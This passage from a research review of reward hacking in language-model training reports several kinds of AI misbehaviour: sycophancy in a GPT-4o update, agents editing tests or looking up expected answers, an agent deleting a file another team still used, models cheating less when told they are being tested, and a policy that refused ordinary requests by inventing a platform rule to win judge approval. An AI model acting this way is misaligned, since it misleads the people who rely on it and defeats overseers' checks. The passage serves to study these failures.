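Here L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. Regardless of content, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scores 0.5. A panel of language models simulating human raters compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

| Dataset | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward |
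|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

By this measure, the learned reward models were about as useful as a word count. Another comparison suggests that the panel did not simply prefer long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer answers than the policy trained on length, yet these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding is improbable under the starting policy, so the penalty may have pushed the policy to add description instead. Without the penalty, the policy trained on length won only 53% of comparisons on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

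The reward models learned a strong length bias from training data that favoured longer answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models never became confident about most of the training pairs. Where they were confident, the longer answer had usually been preferred, and nearly all their confident mistakes favoured the longer answer.

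To test whether the data caused the bias, Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until, at every difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the reward model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly. The policy trained on it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. The reward model could therefore learn quality separately from length, and the original bias on Stack came from the data.

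The other datasets are harder to diagnose. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but also cut accuracy to 52.6%, so the reward model had apparently learned little besides length. WebGPT has fewer than 20,000 comparisons, so the cause could as easily be too little data as a limit of the network. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation, from 0.67 to 0.62. Some other feature of the better replies probably correlates with length, and counting longer and shorter winners does not reveal it.

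More recent reward models can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using solutions that a language model had rewritten to be at least two or three times as long with the same answer. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was verbose. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI, scored 56.2% on verbose correct solutions and 81.2% on concise ones. Perhaps developers had trained these models to resist padding and overcorrected, since a long solution to a mathematics problem is not necessarily padded.

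The accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions did not shrink with model size. In two of the newer models, both from Skywork and the Qwen family, the gap was 11.8 percentage points at 0.6 billion parameters and 13.9 at 8 billion. When the researchers cancelled the length signal inside the AllenAI model, its accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones stayed at about 81%. The network already contained most of what it needed to rank those solutions correctly, which rules out limited capacity as the main cause.

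Length also matters less in some settings than the 2023 results suggest. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training dataset, reports that a reward model choosing among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. However, this is light optimisation, because none of the five answers was written to exploit the scores. PPO, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring answers, more than doubled the length of answers on WebGPT.

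### Agreement with the user

People usually rate helpful answers highly, and helpful answers often agree with what the user already thinks, except when the user is wrong or about to do something rash. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that handled these exceptions badly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

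The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how individually harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply one point above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply two points higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the total weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If both get 20%, the primary signal keeps only 60%, and the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, that lead multiplies the flattering reply's probability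 relative to the candid reply's by about seven.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because it scored the model partly by thumbs ratings, it could hardly detect a flaw that led users to give a thumbs-up. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were good.

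The main cause was that the users who rated replies liked many of the flattering ones. A larger network trained on the same ratings would have predicted that approval more accurately and rewarded flattery at least as much. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much more sycophantic the update was, so the incident is good evidence of the mechanism but not of the size of the effect.

### Formatting and confident tone

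Headings, lists and a firm tone often accompany careful work, but they are also easy to add to careless work. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when a reward model compresses many qualities into one number. A policy can raise its score by producing more of them, which is easier than improving its reasoning.

The Gemma-based reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested was 87.6% accurate when the good answer had the richer style and 42.4% accurate when the bad answer had it. If the differences between its scores are roughly normal with a constant spread, these accuracies imply that a richer style moved the comparison about 1.4 times as much as being the good answer did. An optimiser that can improve either quality or style will gain more from style, which is also easier to improve. Their reweighting experiment showed that this bias came largely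 from the data.

The blind spot for confident tone is more likely to involve the raters themselves. Someone who can't check a claim has to judge it partly by how it sounds, and Wang and colleagues list an authoritative tone among the traits that consistently won human approval during training. In the PRISM comparison, for example, a rater who did not know the name of South Africa's president might have preferred the less cautious answer. Raters who know the subject would catch some confidently stated errors.

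### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, either asking it to score answers directly or training a reward model on its verdicts. This is much cheaper than paying people. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy then optimises one model's approximation of human values, and inherits that model's blind spots and preferences in wording.

Generic answers can score well with such judges. Favoured vocabulary scored well in Wahi's production system, as did stories with the same opening line in experiments by Raychev and colleagues. A bigger judge would not have detected the repeated opening either, because its input did not show that other stories began the same way.

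Judges are more dependable when they look for a specific fault and have the evidence in front of them. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and found a language-model judge highly effective at spotting the unambiguous cases. A judge can also catch cheating that a person misses by reading too quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes skimming solutions by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that automated graders had marked as cheating. The researcher first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. On closer reading, the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference was material.

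In a small experiment, a researcher had a weak language model write many solutions to mathematics problems from the public dataset MATH, and trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs to tell solutions with correct final answers from solutions with wrong ones. The classifier then picked the best of n solutions to new problems. As n grew, and selection relied more on the classifier's judgement, the share of correct answers often rose at first and then fell.

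This is the closest case to model insufficiency in the strict sense among those with a learned scorer. The labels came from an answer key, so no rater had preferred the wrong solutions, and the training and test solutions were of the same kind. A classifier built on a weak model may be unable to recognise some errors in reasoning. But this one was trained on 15,000 pairs, and with more data it might have learned to recognise some of them.

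The same researcher also built a deliberately hostile score, by taking the weak classifier's score and subtracting a small multiple ε of a stronger classifier's score:

hostile score = (1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score

Suppose a correct solution has a weak score of 0.90 and a strong score of 0.90, while a wrong one has 0.89 and 0.10. With ε = 0.05, the correct solution gets 0.81 and the wrong one 0.84, so the wrong one is selected even though its weak score is only 0.01 lower. In the experiment, the share of correct answers also fell a long way before the weak score dropped noticeably. The weak classifier evidently ranked many wrong solutions just below the top, so a small change to the selection score was enough to select them. This is adversarial Goodhart in the narrow sense, because someone designed the selection score to do harm, and it would be difficult to detect from the weak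 score alone.

### Coding tests and other programmed rewards

For code and mathematics, developers often replace the learned reward with a program. A coding test runs the policy's code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. This requires no rater, and a single test is seldom wrong, but a set of tests covers only a small part of what the code should do.

Suppose a program gives wrong results on a tenth of all inputs. It passes 20 randomly chosen tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If a search tries 20 such programs whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes every test is 93%. The search can therefore select a faulty program because the tests missed its errors, even though nobody cheated.

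An agent that can read the tests can write a program that looks up the expected result for each tested input and does nothing useful for any other. It can also edit the tests. *EvilGenie* reports explicit cheating by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Looking up answers exploits behaviour that the tests don't cover. Editing the tests is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, because it raises the score regardless of what the program does. More tests would help against looking up answers but not against editing the tests.

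Gabor and colleagues found that using tests hidden from the agent to catch cheating added very little to what the language-model judge already detected. Failing a hidden test is weak evidence of cheating, because a program written without cheating also fails if it has a bug.

Another programmed reward, F1, is a common score for short answers that measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "not before 1990" and the policy answers "before 1990", precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, even though the answer states the opposite of the truth. More data would not correct this, because a count of shared words is too simple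 to represent how "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used only programmed rewards, such as unit tests, exact matches and F1. Even so, in one run the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the decline.

### How often AI agents cheat

Researchers now measure how often trained agents exploit the checks that grade their work. NIST, the US standards agency, links this behaviour to reinforcement learning, because loopholes in training tasks can lead models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward. An agent's cheating rate is therefore evidence about the rewards used in training, but it is indirect, because it measures behaviour in a new setting and after anything the developer did to discourage cheating.

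The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA's Ukrainian report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives further rates.

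Other tests count different things. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave models hacking exercises and counted any shortcut that went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives results for coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, reproduces them. The benchmark peralice used consists mostly of honeypots, tasks with a tempting shortcut built in.

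| Test | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% each, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| peralice, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 30% |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, GPT-5.5 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%, GPT-5.4 14.1% |
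| Anthropic's impossible coding problems, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 45.0% |

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's scenarios, but Opus 5.5 cheats about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's benchmark. Comparisons between models are therefore safest within a single test, and none of these figures is an estimate of how often agents cheat in everyday use.

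Difficulty accounts for some of the variation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored near the task. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Anthropic's impossible problems are the extreme case, because an agent can only cheat or fail. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed as many tasks as before, so most of these shortcuts had been unnecessary.

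Instructions against cheating have mixed effects. On the impossible coding problems, a prompt telling the model not to cheat lowered Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, notes that agents sometimes break such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

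Many of these agents exploit errors knowingly. Thaman found an explicit rationale in the written reasoning of 72% of cheating episodes, often one that presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. This behaviour is closer to that of a policy that models its evaluator than to that of one exploiting an overly simple reward model, although both need a gap between the check and the goal.

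A policy that can recognise a test may cheat less while it is being measured. In one honeypot, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and covered a single environment, but it is a reason to treat low cheating rates for the newest models with caution. Measurements can also be wrong because detection usually relies on people or language-model judges, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) addresses this by planting shortcuts in its tasks that a program can detect automatically.

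Most of these tests run agents one at a time, but agents that share their work can copy an exploit instead of discovering it. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding one, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent in a team of 100 will. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents, using 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

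## Richer reward models and retraining

Developers can add detail to a reward model without enlarging the network. They can score several attributes of an answer separately, write a checklist for each prompt, score a solution step by step, or let a judge reason before scoring. They can also collect outputs that one reward model scored too highly and train the next one on them.

### Several scored attributes

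A multi-attribute reward model gives an answer several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for completeness, and combines them with a formula. A large enough network could learn to output the combined score directly, but separate scores have practical advantages. Raters can label each attribute, so training does not have to infer which difference between two answers made a rater prefer one. Developers can also choose a formula that stops a high score on one attribute from making up for a low score on another. For example, if one answer scores 0.2 for accuracy and 1.0 for completeness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.5, an equal average ranks the first answer higher (0.60 against 0.55), while taking the lower of each answer's two scores ranks the second higher (0.5 against 0.2).

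The closest experimental evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a language model on medical questions with a reward that mostly favoured completeness. Three leading models then rated its answers from 1 to 7 on separate attributes, but these ratings were not used in training. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The unweighted average of the four fell by 0.95, so a reward based on that average would have penalised the change. But training on the ratings would also have favoured answers that the judges overrate on each attribute, and the experiment does not estimate how many of these the model would have found.

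### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about a child's fever, one criterion might be warning against aspirin. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric can therefore include details that matter for a single question, which a general reward model would have to learn from rare examples.

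Mahmoud and colleagues tested two graders on medical and science questions, using a policy with 7 billion parameters. They compared each grader's marks with those of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader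 was still improving when training ended.

About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same.

The rubrics also had a flaw that no grader could correct. The panel of three models preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking for false claims or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The rubrics averaged about 26 criteria each but gave little weight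 to accuracy and concision, and training produced longer answers with more false claims. The link between the weights and the decline is a correlation, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports that, with a fixed rubric, the score from a stronger judge rises and then falls while the training score keeps improving. A difference in strictness between the two judges cannot explain the fall, because it would keep the gap between their scores constant. As a remedy, the paper proposes varying the rubric during training.

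### Step-by-step scoring

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can show where an argument goes wrong. A formula then turns the step scores into a reward, and the choice of formula matters a lot. Suppose a solution has two introductory steps that score 0.9 each, followed by a faulty calculation that scores −0.5. If the formula adds the scores, the reward is 1.3, and deleting the calculation raises it to 1.8.

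Cheng, Qiao and colleagues observed this in training (*Stop Summation*, 2025). When step scores were summed, policies learned to write preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. The researchers then valued each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With this change, training on step scores alone matched the results of training on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps. Their best model also used checked answers for a tenth of its rewards, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

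Scoring a solution by its worst step removes the benefit of padding a flawed solution with good steps, but it can still reward leaving out the difficult part. In the example above, deleting the faulty calculation raises the lowest score from −0.5 to 0.9. Cheng and colleagues saw policies shorten their solutions to one step or none.

In an extreme case reported in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using the lowest step score from a Qwen process reward model as the reward. The reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which the reward model did not penalise because it contained no error.

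With a different process reward model, from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the original policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it did not come from correct solutions either. This was a hard test, because such a small policy solves almost none of these problems and gives the reward model few correct solutions to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues' better results came mostly from larger policies.

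*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that different formulas led to different exploits:

- When the reward model judged the whole response without checking its format, the policy failed the given problem, appended another problem that came with a solution, and received full marks.
- When the average step score made up 40% of the reward and the verdict on the whole solution 60%, solutions gained more and more steps. A failed solution with one bad step in four earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 from its steps, and adding 16 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.38.
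- When another formula had no penalty for writing too few steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that writes out its reasoning can redo a calculation or check a claim against the question before giving a score. The score can then depend on intermediate results that the network could not compute in a single pass.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested LLM judges using a 120-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9, then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the judges gave only a score, most policies eventually earned the maximum from the judge they trained against, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. A rubric written by the gold judge did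 not prevent it either, although it raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, even when the judge had only 4 billion parameters and an agreement of 85.9. They rose slowly at first, then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. When one of these policies was asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy. It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, praised its own refusal, and invented a rule that banned the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its outputs, and all of them used the same strategy.

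The gold judge rated these refusals highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 also rated them highly. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3.

The reasoning judges led to high gold scores only if their training included the gold judge's own written reasoning. With judges trained without it, gold scores rose and then fell, as usual. A likely explanation is that the judges copied the gold judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge could also fool the gold judge. If so, as a proxy imitates a gold model more closely, a larger share of its remaining errors are the gold model's own, and a high gold score becomes weaker evidence of true utility.

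### Retraining on fresh labels

As a policy changes, its outputs grow less like the reward model's training data, so developers can label its current outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. In a post about the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation, Leo Gao predicted that this would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. Even after retraining, selection still favours outputs that the reward model overrates because of random error.

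In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though a little overoptimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

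Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, but it quadrupled the amount of data by the last round. Training on only the newest labels kept the amount of data the same and still prevented the collapse, so much of the benefit came from labelling the right outputs.

Wolf and colleagues retrained the reward model over several rounds and got the best results when they restarted each round from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy instead, retraining the reward model did not undo the overoptimisation from the early rounds, and the policy's average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round.

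### Adversarial training

Instead of waiting for ordinary training to find a reward model's errors, developers can search for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write outputs that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Its reward was

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ was between 8 and 12. This formula applied only when R₁ was above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the policy received a large penalty. With λ = 10, an output that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21, while one that scores 1 on both earns −9.

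The attack worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attacked model had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked, respectively. Each model had a different weakness. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation.

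In separate experiments with 8-billion-parameter reward models, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these outputs to the training data. They paired each with an ordinary answer, marked the ordinary answer as preferred, and trained a new reward model from scratch. The pairs needed no human labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before getting worse, although their best results were only slightly better. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

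Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policies worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted because the examples were too similar. The attack also cannot find outputs that both reward models overrate. It stopped finding errors after two rounds, but some remained, and ordinary training eventually found them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes one exploit replacing another. Researchers trained a model to critique answers and rewarded critiques that resembled human ones. They first measured resemblance by recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model covered, and the model wrote too many critiques. They then tried a similarity score based on F1 and a learned scorer. After longer training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. If each repetition counts as a match, this would raise precision and therefore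 F1. For example, one match and one miss give a precision of 1/2, while four copies of the match and one miss give 4/5. In response, the researchers told the similarity judge to check for repetition first.

Wang and colleagues also expect that a policy and evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Retraining can only correct errors that the source of the new labels recognises. Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not reveal this problem because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the result.

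### Whether a simpler proxy would be safer

A commenter on Gao's post argued for making the proxy simpler than the version that best fits the training data. They saw overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the score on a finite sample stands in for performance on everything else. Regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, reduces overfitting, so it might also make a proxy more robust.

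When data are scarce, estimation error can make a richer reward model less accurate than a simpler one. Suppose the true utility is x − 0.02x³, and the data cover only x between 0 and 2, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each observation. At x = 10, the true utility is −10, and the best straight line overestimates it by about 19. A cubic curve is correct there on average, but with 100 examples its prediction has a standard error of about 48, so it is usually further off than the line. With 10,000 examples the standard error falls to 4.8, and the cubic is much more accurate than the line.

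An optimiser choosing x between 0 and 10 picks x = 10 every time if it uses the line, but only about four times in ten if it uses the cubic fitted to 100 examples, because the cubic's errors can fall in either direction. If true utility had instead curved upwards, as x + 0.02x³, x = 10 would have been the best choice. The optimiser would still have picked it every time with the line, but would sometimes have picked a worse value with the cubic.

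Gao replied to the commenter that regularisation fails when the simplest generalisation of the training data is bad, or when the data are flawed. The downward curve is an example of a bad simple generalisation. Another would be a reward model that predicts whether an answer will convince the rater, which may be simpler than judging whether the answer is true. A preference for simplicity makes such mistakes more likely. Neither a simpler model nor a richer one can close the gap between people's labels and what they want.

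Scott Garrabrant, who first proposed the four variants of Goodhart's law, gave a different reason for using a simple proxy against true adversaries. If the proxy is complicated, an adversary can offer a plan that scores well and also serves its own purposes. Garrabrant tentatively suggested choosing a proxy so simple, and optimising it so hard, that nothing unrelated to the score survives. If the only goal is to reach Mars as fast as possible, a plan that also serves an adversary will probably lose to a faster plan that doesn't. Garrabrant stressed that this is not a good plan, because the fastest route to Mars may involve acceleration that kills the passengers. The approach limits an adversary's influence by making model insufficiency as bad as possible.

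If a reward model is too simple and faces no adversary, there is little reason to simplify it further unless data are scarce. Extra detail helps if the data can determine it in the regions the optimiser will reach.

### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must communicate about the true utility before a very capable agent could safely maximise a proxy. In their model, each possible outcome has a true utility between −1 and 1. The agent knows exactly how its actions lead to outcomes and chooses whatever maximises the proxy. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about.

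Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two agents. The first behaves at random, so it has no skill and does little good or harm. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable and maximises a random reward function. It is much more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world into a state that nobody wants. They set a safety threshold t between the average true utilities of these two cases and call anything below it catastrophic.

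For the agent's expected true utility to reach t, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true utility:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(t, b)

D(t, b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

Here b is the average true utility from maximising the best proxy that contains no information, plus half the standard deviation of that utility to allow for outcomes worth less than zero. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

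The factor D(t, b) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, it is about 4 bits. The factor 1/p is larger when the designer can't predict which outcomes will be possible. A proxy that identifies one safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent will go through a million outcomes on average to find one it can reach, and the bound is about 4 million bits. Making b a thousand times smaller adds 5 bits to D, while making each outcome a thousand times less likely to be attainable multiplies the whole bound by a thousand.

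### The proof in a simple case

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the proof with outcomes that are either safe (value 1) or unsafe (value 0). Suppose each outcome is safe with probability 0.001 and attainable with probability 0.01, all independently.

1. Give every outcome a random label from 1 to 100, then draw one label at random. Only outcomes with that label are attainable. This leaves each outcome with the required 1% chance.
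2. The designer does not know which label will come up, so the proxy has to work for all 100. Whichever it is, the agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome with that label.
3. If the proxy contained no information, each of these 100 choices would be safe with probability 0.001. Raising the probability for one label to v requires at least D(v, 0.001) bits about the outcomes with that label.
4. Outcomes with different labels have independent values, so information about one group is no help with another, and the requirements add up.
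5. D is a convex function, so the total is smallest when every label has the same probability of a safe choice. To reach an average of 0.5, the proxy needs at least 100 × D(0.5, 0.001), or about 400 bits.

These bits must come from the designer, so a larger network alone does not supply them. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so 4 million bits would require at least 4 million comparisons if there were no other source. Written rubrics and separate attribute labels can provide more information per answer, which is a reason to use richer feedback as well as richer models.

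### Testing the independence assumption

The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent values, so learning that one poisoning is bad reveals nothing about the next. Reward models are useful only because this assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and different groups have independent values. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most easily attained group.

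They argue that grouping need not lower the bound much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In their calculation, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the group is no easier to attain than any one member. But outcomes can be equally likely to be attainable without being attainable in the same cases. If a group has 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable 1% of the time, at least one of them is attainable 99.996% of the time. The factor 1/p then falls from 100 to almost 1, and the bound from 400 bits to about 4. Safe behaviour often forms such a group, since there are many ways to write a harmless answer and usually at least one is available.

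Independence between groups is also doubtful, because a rule such as "do not deceive people" applies to a vast number of otherwise different outcomes. If 50,000 bits could fully describe the true utility, no proxy would need more than 50,000 bits of information about it, however many outcomes there were. A bound in the billions therefore assumes that people's preferences contain billions of bits that do not follow from more general principles.

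Marklund and colleagues also assume that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the true utility. Reward models built from language models have already learned much about which outcomes are possible, which can reduce the number of alternatives a proxy has to rank.

Their estimate of the bound's size for a coding agent is the weakest part of the argument. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But by their derivation, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one out. The theorem is a good reason to expect trouble when a designer fixes a proxy before knowing what an agent will be able to do, but it does not show that the information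 needed is unobtainable.

### Limited optimisation and learning online

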